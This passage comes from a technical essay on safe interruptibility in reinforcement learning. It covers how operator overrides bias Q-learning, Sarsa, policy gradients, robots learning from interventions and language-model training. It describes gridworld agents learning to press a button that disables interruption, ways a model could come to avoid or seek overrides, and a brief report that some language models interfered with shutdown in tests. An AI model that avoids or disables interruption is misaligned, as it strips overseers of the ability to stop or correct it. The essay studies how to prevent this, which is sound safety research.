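at the n-th visit to a state. Their proof puts the probability of each joint action at no less than a constant times 1/n, but multiplying out the schedule gives (cc′)ᵐ/n², apart from the number of joint actions. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the guarantee fails. Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) in both exponents repairs it, and for one agent this gives the square roots of the 2016 paper. Their other schedule, based on log t, is valid as printed.

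The repaired schedule weakens the buttons, especially when there are many agents. With c′ = 1, the cap on the interruption probability at the 10,000th visit is 0.99 for one agent, 0.9 for two and 0.37 for ten. *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, an article from EPFL, where the work was done, rules out using the method unsupervised in the self-driving shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion. It suggests training the algorithm in a simulated city first, then installing it with a low exploration rate.

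### Learners that see only their own actions

Many systems use *independent learners*, which record only their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a small coordination game to prove that a neutral rule is not enough for these learners. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both get a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The game has one state, and γ = 0. The operators call for an interruption at every step, forcing A to play 0 and B to play 1.

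Suppose B currently ranks 1 higher. When A plays 0, it earns a reward only if B also plays 0, so B has to escape interruption, explore and then happen to pick 0:

P(reward | A plays 0) = (1 − θ) · ε/2

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. The update to A's entry for 0 therefore depends on the cap, which violates the second condition.

The interruptions can also change which actions the agents prefer. If B ranks 0 higher, A should learn to play 0, which would succeed 95% of the time without interruptions. At θ = 0.9, B's operator forces B to play 1 so often that playing 0 succeeds only 9.5% of the time, and A learns to play 1 instead. Likewise, B learns to play 0 because A's operator keeps forcing A to play 0. When the operators leave, A usually plays 1 and B usually plays 0, so they match on only 9.5% of steps until they relearn.

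### Deleting single steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues repair this by giving every agent a signal after each step that tells it whether the operators interrupted anyone. The agents then delete the steps on which somebody was interrupted. On the remaining steps, B follows its base policy, so A's results no longer depend on θ:

| B's own ranking | Average reward for A's action 0, no interruptions | All steps, θ = 0.9 | Uninterrupted steps only, θ = 0.9 |
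|---|---|---|---|
| 1 higher | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0 higher | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

Independent learners with a neutral rule then meet the definition. Infinite exploration survives the deletion because the exploration proof counts only uninterrupted steps anyway.

The *pruning lemma* behind this result states that, given the state and an agent's own action, the rewards and next states in the remaining data have the same probabilities as without interruptions. Bayes' rule shows what it needs. With a as the joint action,

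P(r, s′ | s, a, kept) = P(r, s′ | s, a) · P(kept | s, a, r, s′) / P(kept | s, a)

The last two factors cancel only if the chance of keeping a step doesn't depend on its reward or next state. This holds in the 2016 framework because whether to interrupt is drawn at random before the environment responds. Deleting whole episodes violates the condition, because whether an early step is kept then depends on what happened later.

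Deleting interrupted experience can discard nearly all of the data. If the operators call for an interruption at every step, m agents keep a fraction (1 − θ)ᵐ of their data. At θ = 0.9, this is 1% for two agents and one step in ten billion for ten agents. One reviewer called the method "overly strong" and asked what would change if the agents shared a model of the interruptions instead.

Another reviewer pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange information. The published paper accepts that safe interruptibility may be impossible for agents that do not communicate, and that the cars would need common norms for communicating. The signal must also be trustworthy. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) note in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work assumed agents perceive their environment perfectly. They show that once an adversary interferes, a designer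 has to trade the probability of reaching the optimal policy against the probability of escaping a danger the adversary creates.

### When the operator decides what counts as interrupted

The pruning lemma fails if operators label a step after seeing how it turned out. Suppose the operator in the episode example marks the move from s1 to s3 as interrupted after seeing where the agent landed. Deleting that single step raises the value of s1 from 1/3 to 2/3, the same error as deleting the whole episode. El Mhamdi and colleagues note in their appendix that if operators can label any transition as interrupted, they can make a state disappear from the agent's data.

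An operator can do this by accident. People take time to react, so an engineer might also delete the half-second before each button press. That half-second probably contains the mistake that made the operator press, while the log keeps the occasions when the same action went well. Labelling interruptions without delay doesn't help if the operator can foresee an outcome that the agent cannot, as with the hidden hazard.

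Groups of learners need a further condition. The same reviewer who asked about the two definitions suspected that the lemma's proof had dropped a condition on the other agents' actions. The factorisation in the appendix is valid, but its last step assumes that the uninterrupted steps contain the other agents' actions in their usual proportions. A supervisor who vetoes particular proposals breaks this assumption. Suppose B proposes 1 on 95% of steps and its supervisor blocks 90% of those proposals. Of 1,000 steps, the agents keep 95 on which B plays 1 and 50 on which it plays 0. A's entry for 0 then moves towards 0.34 instead of 0.05. Such vetoes do not bias a single Q-learning agent, because it records the action it executed, but A has no record of what B did.

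If both conditions hold, the operators may change their habits as often as they like and base them on everything that has happened so far. They can affect how much data remains and which states it comes from, but not what the agent learns on average from each remaining step. If an operator labels steps after the fact, each change in her habits changes the values the agent is learning. When she marks 30% of the moves into s3, s1 appears to be worth 0.39 and the agent prefers b. At 90%, s1 appears to be worth 0.61 and the agent prefers a, although the task has not changed.

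## Which off-policy guarantees survive in larger, trained systems?

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, interruptions can change how often it updates an entry, but not the value the entry converges to. A neural network has no separate entries, so each update also changes the estimates for other states, and what the agent learns can depend on where the operator sends it. The one-step Q-learning target still doesn't depend on who chose the action, but in a large system this no longer guarantees that the agent learns the right values.

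### When states share parameters

Most practical problems have too many states for a table. The simplest alternative, *linear* function approximation, describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers x(s, a), called features. It estimates the Q-value as a weighted sum of these features, x(s, a) · w. The learner adjusts only the weights w, whereas a neural network learns the features as well. A table is the special case of linear approximation with one weight per entry.

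Suppose a robot can go or wait in two warehouse aisles that have the same features. Going is worth 0 in aisle A and 1 in aisle B, and waiting is worth 0.5 in both. The robot has a single estimate w for going, and learning moves it towards the value that minimises

d_A · (0 − w)² + d_B · (1 − w)²

where d_A and d_B are the shares of its "go" steps that happen in each aisle. The minimum is at w = d_B. If 20% of these steps happen in aisle B, the estimate is 0.2 and the robot waits in both aisles. If the operator's overrides raise the share to 80%, the estimate becomes 0.8 and the robot goes in both.

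The fixed point moves even though the operator has only forced actions, the log is correct, and the learning rule passes the "neutral" check of El Mhamdi and colleagues. It moves because it is a compromise between states, and the operator influences how much each state counts.

If the features distinguished the two aisles, the robot could learn both values exactly, and the shares would not matter in the limit. Large networks can distinguish most states, so the effect is probably smaller in practice than in this example. But training is finite, and a network tends to be least accurate where it has little data, including on states and actions that an operator rarely permits.

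### Weights that grow without limit

Since Leemon Baird published a counterexample in 1995, researchers have widely believed that Q-learning with linear approximation can diverge, meaning that its weights grow without bound. An operator can cause this divergence in a very small environment.

The agent starts in state u, where its only action leads to state v for no reward. In v, action a ends the episode with a reward of 0, and action b ends it with a reward of −1. The operator's interruptions force b. The learner estimates the value of the action in u as w and the value of a in v as 2w, and it has a separate weight for b. The correct value of w is 0, so the approximation can represent every Q-value exactly.

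Let γ = 0.9, and let w start at 1. Each step changes w as follows:

in u: w rises by α · (0.9 · 2w − w) = 0.8αw

a in v: w falls by 2α · (2w − 0) = 4αw

Without an operator, the agent takes action a almost every time it reaches state v, and w shrinks to 0. If overrides take effect on more than 80% of its visits to v, the increases outweigh the decreases and w grows without limit. The cap 1 − 1/√n from the 2016 paper reaches 80% at the 25th visit and keeps rising. This schedule guarantees convergence when values are stored in a table, but here it makes w diverge, even though the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

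Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, prove a more favourable result for an agent that nobody interrupts. Building on a 2024 proof by Sean Meyn that the weights stay bounded, they show that

E‖wₜ‖² ≤ B₁ · ‖w₀‖² / (t + t₀)^(B₂α) + B₃

where ‖w‖ is the size of the weight vector, α sets the scale of the learning rates and the other letters are constants. The influence of the initial weights fades, but B₃ does not. The weights therefore end up in a bounded region, whereas the same paper shows that a table converges to Q∗. A bounded table of estimates can still rank the actions wrongly.

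The theorem allows the policy that produces the data to keep changing, but only as a function of the learner's weights. The agent must follow a softmax rule that stays close to greedy, with a small amount of random exploration. A nearly greedy agent keeps testing the actions it values most, so if their estimates are too high, experience corrects them, just as taking a in v pulls w back down. An operator who forces b prevents that correction, so the theorem does not cover her. The example shows that no extension could cover every operator.

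Most earlier analyses of linear Q-learning needed changes to the algorithm or stronger assumptions. Some studied a version that projects the weights back into a fixed region after each update. In the example, this would also stop w from growing, but the estimate would stay at the edge of the region instead of at 0.

### Targets that span several steps

Many deep learning systems use rewards from several steps before they fall back on an estimate. The two-step version of the Q-learning target is

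r + γ · r′ + γ² · max over b of Q(s″, b)

where r′ is the reward from the next executed action and s″ is the state after it. Rewards then travel back through the estimates faster, but r′ depends on whether the operator overrode that action.

In the two-state example from the earlier sections, the operator forces the worthless action in s2 with probability p. The two-step target for going to s2 is, on average,

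1 + 0.5 · (1 − p) + 0.25 · (value of s1)

When p is above 0.3, an agent with this target learns to stay in s1, as Sarsa does. When p is close to 1, its values are 1.45 for going and 1.8 for staying, the same as Sarsa's. Turning on multi-step returns in a Q-learning program therefore removes its indifference to interruptions.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* describes this effect for random moves. Its experiments used Rainbow, a deep version of Q-learning that normally uses multi-step returns, but with the number of steps set to one to avoid "partial on-policy behavior". With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which would have made its later moves random.

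The importance weights π(a | s)/ρ(a | s) that correct interrupted episodes also work for a multi-step target. The learner multiplies everything after the first reward by the weight for the next executed action. Suppose the base policy always chooses a in s2. The weight is 1/(1 − p) if the agent executes a, and 0 if the operator forces b. The weights average to 1, and the target for going averages to 2, the correct value.

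The learner needs the operator's current override probability, p. If she overrides 90% of the time and the learner still uses last month's 50%, its weight is 2 instead of 10. With an otherwise correct table, the target then averages 1.2 instead of 2. If her rate instead falls from 90% to 50%, the outdated weight of 10 raises the average target to 6.

A simpler repair is to end each multi-step return at the first overridden step and use the Q-learning estimate from there. If the operator takes over in s2, the target becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The learner then only needs to know which steps were overridden. This works as long as the operator cannot foresee outcomes using information missing from the agent's state.

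### Replaying old experience

Deep Q-learning systems usually store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so the buffer may contain steps from a time when the operator interrupted differently.

Replaying old steps is harmless with a table and one-step targets, because a stored step records what the environment did after an executed action, and the learner recomputes the rest of the target from its latest estimates. Replay can even help if the operator has become stricter, since the agent can keep learning from the times when she still let it act. Safe Sarsa can also use old steps if it draws a fresh next action, but ordinary Sarsa would reuse the stored next actions, including those the operator forced. A learner with importance weights has to store the override probability that applied when it recorded each step.

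When states share parameters, the buffer determines how much each state counts. Rainbow's buffer in the gridworld experiments held the latest 10,000 steps. Suppose aisle B's share of the robot's "go" steps jumps from 20% to 80%. Once half the buffer has been replaced, aisle B's share of the "go" steps in it is 50%, and the robot's estimate moves towards 0.5. A larger buffer slows the change, and if the buffer never deletes anything, the estimate averages over all the operator's past habits.

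### Two early experiments

Richard Möhn tried to observe the effect of interruptions in cart-pole, a standard task in which the learner moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. In the interrupted version, the episode ends whenever the cart goes more than 1.0 unit right of the centre. Möhn compared Q-learning with Sarsa(λ), a multi-step form of Sarsa, and first concluded that interruptions noticeably influenced both.

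He withdrew this after Armstrong pointed out a flaw in how he had counted time steps to the left and right of the centre. Writing as rmoehn, he explained that he had included the steps an uninterrupted cart took after crossing the line and coming back. An interrupted cart never had such steps, so even a learner that ignored interruptions completely would have seemed to avoid the right side.

For a second report, *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, he stopped counting at the first crossing in both versions and collected ten times as much data. Each learner went through at least 156 training rounds of 200 episodes, with up to 500 steps per episode. These were the cart's average positions, with standard deviations in brackets:

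| Learner | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.056 (0.450) | −0.116 (0.374) |
| Q-learning | −0.074 (0.485) | −0.160 (0.394) |

Both carts stayed slightly further left with interruptions, and the shift was larger for Q-learning than for Sarsa(λ). Möhn declined to draw a conclusion, partly because the distribution for Q-learning had looked stable for six million steps and then started to change again.

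Even a clear shift would not have contradicted the 2016 theorem. Möhn's interruptions ended the episode, so the cart could earn no further reward. This changes the Q-learning target, so Q-learning should learn to avoid the line. He suggested repeating the experiment with interruptions that switch to another policy, as in the 2016 paper.

The off-switch task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* comes closer to the theory. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the agent takes the direct route, half the time an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The button that disables the interruption lies on a detour. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task for language-model agents, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12.

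The agent therefore earns 42 on the direct route if it is not interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −29. It always earns 38 on the detour. An agent that takes interruptions into account gains 67 points by pressing the button, while one that ignores them loses 4.

The experimenters trained Rainbow and A2C, an on-policy method, for a million steps each. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow avoided this, as the theory predicts, but only after the experimenters changed what it recorded. When the agent proposed to move left on the interruption tile, the environment made it push up against a wall instead, so Rainbow had to record "up" rather than "left".

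This is good evidence that a deep Q-learning agent can remain safely interruptible in a tiny world with one fixed interruption rule. The task did not quite match the theory, though, because whether the agent could leave the tile depended on an earlier random draw. In their version, Langlois and Everitt added a cell to the grid so that interruptions would not depend on the past. Neither study varied the operator's habits during training.

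### Robots that learn from interventions

In current robotics research, people routinely take over from a robot while it learns. They usually want the robot to learn from their corrections, which is not a goal of safe interruptibility, but their behaviour is still informative.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The value of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not someone intervened. People stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while, so their initiation function depended on the history. Their corrections were also worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. The researchers then built a simulated operator whose probability of intervening depends on whether progress over the last k steps is below a threshold. Six learning algorithms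 ranked in the same order with this operator as with the real users. This is encouraging, but the researchers had tuned k and the threshold on human data, and six algorithms are a small test.

Some operators follow an explicit procedure that depends on how earlier episodes went. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that operators complete the first three to five episodes themselves, then let the robot explore, and take over for a whole episode if it fails five times in a row. The timing of interventions significantly affected how well some of the algorithms learned. Tabular Q-learning would converge to the same values regardless of this timing, but these robots use neural networks and stop training after a limited number of episodes.

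Interventions also become rarer as robots improve. *GAINS* (2026) reports that the share of steps with interventions fell during training for every method it compared. That decline could mean that a robot has become competent or that it has learned to stay where its operator rarely intervenes. A researcher could tell these apart by giving the robot a way to prevent interventions that doesn't help with the task, like the button in the gridworld, and checking whether the robot uses it.

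What a robot learns about interventions depends on how its designers use them. *OHP-RL* (2026) keeps both the human's action and the one the robot had proposed. The reinforcement learning update uses the human's action because Q-learning's guarantee requires the action that the robot executed. A separate part of the algorithm treats the robot's proposal as a rejected alternative, so the robot learns the human's preference while the record of what happened stays accurate.

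Other methods penalize the agent for interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues mention one that uses interventions as negative feedback, and *MILE* (2025) mentions another that adds a penalty for each. In the two-state example, suppose the agent loses c whenever its move to s2 leads to an override. Q-learning then assigns a value of 2 − 4cp/3 to always going to s2, and prefers to stay in s1 once cp is above 0.15. With c = 0.5, the threshold is p = 0.3, the same as for Sarsa. The penalty may teach a robot to avoid mistakes, but it would also reward the robot for disabling the button.

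*Q-OIL* does the opposite and adds a bonus b to every step that a human controls, to encourage the robot to try what people do. If the bonus entered the ordinary value estimates, it would spread back to earlier states and reward the mistakes that made someone step in. The robot would learn to seek interruptions. To prevent this, the method trains two networks, or "critics":

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

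optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Both targets take a′ from the robot's own policy, which is the same fix that Safe Sarsa uses. The optimistic critic guides the policy, but the bonus cannot spread because both targets use the task critic for the next state.

Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the bonus disappears by itself. They sample stored steps uniformly, so the proportion with a bonus equals the cumulative intervention rate, which falls to zero as people stop intervening. But that rate is an average over all the data. For a particular action in a particular state, the optimistic critic adds b times the fraction of stored attempts that were made by a human. If people took the action 100 times and the robot then took it 900 times, 10% of the bonus would remain. The whole bonus remains if only people ever took the action. The robot's preferences can therefore depend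 on its operator's habits even after the operator has left, unless the robot tries those actions often enough itself.

### Policy gradients

Q-learning chooses actions by comparing values. A policy-gradient method instead adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if the reward that followed was better than expected. In its simplest form, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

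(G − baseline) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where G is the discounted reward from that step on, the baseline is an estimate of what the agent would normally get and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely.

If the operator replaces an action and the learner credits the result to its own proposal, this update rewards or punishes an action the agent never took. A designer can "mask" the overridden step by skipping its policy update. But G at earlier steps also includes the results of the override, and masking doesn't remove them. In the two-state example with p = 0.8, going to s2 gives an average return of 1.47 if the agent keeps going there, compared with 1.8 for staying in s1. The agent therefore learns to stay in s1, even if it masks every overridden step in s2.

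*AI Safety Gridworlds* says that policy gradient is not safely interruptible but that a simple modification can sometimes make it so. It cites Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper, but they proved their negative result and their repair for Sarsa and left policy search open. One could try replacing the return G in policy gradient with a value estimate trained by Safe Sarsa's rule, which ignores later overrides. If that estimate is accurate and the policy has separate parameters for each state, interruptions should affect only the speed of learning. If states share parameters, the policy would again depend on which states the operator causes the agent to visit often. This argument is by analogy with the tabular proofs, and no theorem covers it yet.

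The drone study by Conrad and colleagues uses masking. They trained their policies for five million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The share of training flights with an override rose from zero to one half over the first two million steps. During an override, the program skipped the policy update but still trained the value estimate on the rewards that followed. Interruptions therefore affect the value estimate and can also affect the policy updates for earlier actions.

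This probably did not teach the drones to avoid their supervisors, because nothing they did could have prevented an override in training. A random schedule set when each override started, how long it lasted and which supervisor made it. If supervisors had intervened whenever another aircraft came close, as they did in some of the later tests, the policy could have learned to avoid situations that led to an override.

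The tests compared pairs of simulated flights that started identically, one with overrides and one without. The last column shows how often only the interrupted flight failed:

| Overrides | Total steps overridden | Only the interrupted flight failed |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | 35% |

The length of the longest unbroken override mattered more than the total length of all overrides. To separate the effect of the drone's memory from that of its changed position, the researchers copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had not been interrupted. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Resetting the memory at the end of an override made collisions more frequent because it also erased useful information. One human operator made the interruptions in a test with 40 flights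 per design. The failure rate was about 65% for the standard policy and 21% to 25% for the redesigned ones.

When an agent has a memory, its state includes the memory's contents. Overrides produce combinations of position and memory that are rare in ordinary flight, so the policy has had little training on them. A tabular theorem would avoid this problem by assuming infinitely many visits to every such state, which no training run can provide.

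### Language models

Developers train language-model agents largely with policy gradients. For tasks with checkable answers, a typical method samples several responses from the current model and makes the ones that score above average more likely. The reward usually comes at the end and applies to the whole response, so if someone overrides part of a response, the resulting score also affects how likely the model is to repeat the parts it wrote itself.

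Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, tested short overrides during this kind of training. A second model reviewed each response up to four times while the first model was writing it. If the second model found an error, it deleted everything from that point on, wrote a correction of up to 64 tokens (word fragments) and handed control back. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems.

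The usual correction with importance weights did not suit this setting, because the ratios multiply over a response. If each of 64 inserted tokens is half as likely under the trained model as under the reviewer, their combined ratio is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to satisfy

β · log[ π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − V(x)

for each problem x and response y, where πₜ is the model before the update, V(x) is the average score of responses without overrides and β controls the size of the change. The right side depends on the finished response and not on who wrote its tokens. In this respect it resembles the Q-learning target. If the model could adjust the probability of every response separately, overrides would only affect which responses it learned from.

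Results were best when the reviewer wrote roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens. When it wrote much more, results were worse than those of training without overrides. Chen and colleagues suggest that heavily corrected responses are too unlike the model's own for it to learn from them. At the better settings, the smaller model's average mathematics score was 35.5, compared with 17.7 after ordinary training. The larger model improved only from 52.7 to 55.7. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, so they are somewhat optimistic for all methods.

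The study measured problem solving and did not test whether the model learned to avoid or seek overrides. A model could learn to seek them. Suppose a careless first step leads to a correct answer 20% of the time on its own and 60% of the time when the reviewer corrects what follows. If the average without overrides is also 20%, corrected responses score 0.4 above it on average, and the update makes both the careless step and the correction more likely. If the model learns the careless step faster than the correction, it comes to depend on the reviewer. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by turning the reviewer off after an initial phase. The score gap between responses with and without overrides also narrowed towards zero, which suggests that the model learned to do without the corrections.

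Most other work on interrupting language-model agents tests models after training. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on website tasks while simulated users added, corrected or withdrew requirements. When users added a requirement, the best model reached the updated goal in about 55% of tasks. These interruptions are messages that the agent should take into account, and no one overrides its actions. Researchers have also tested whether models comply with shutdown instructions, and some models have sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

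Such tests cannot show whether interruptions during training caused the behaviour, because a model may resist or accept a shutdown for many other reasons. To find out, a researcher could train copies of one model with different override rates, including none, and then give each copy a task in which it can prevent an override by giving up a little reward. Another copy could have an operator who changes her override habits halfway through training. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.
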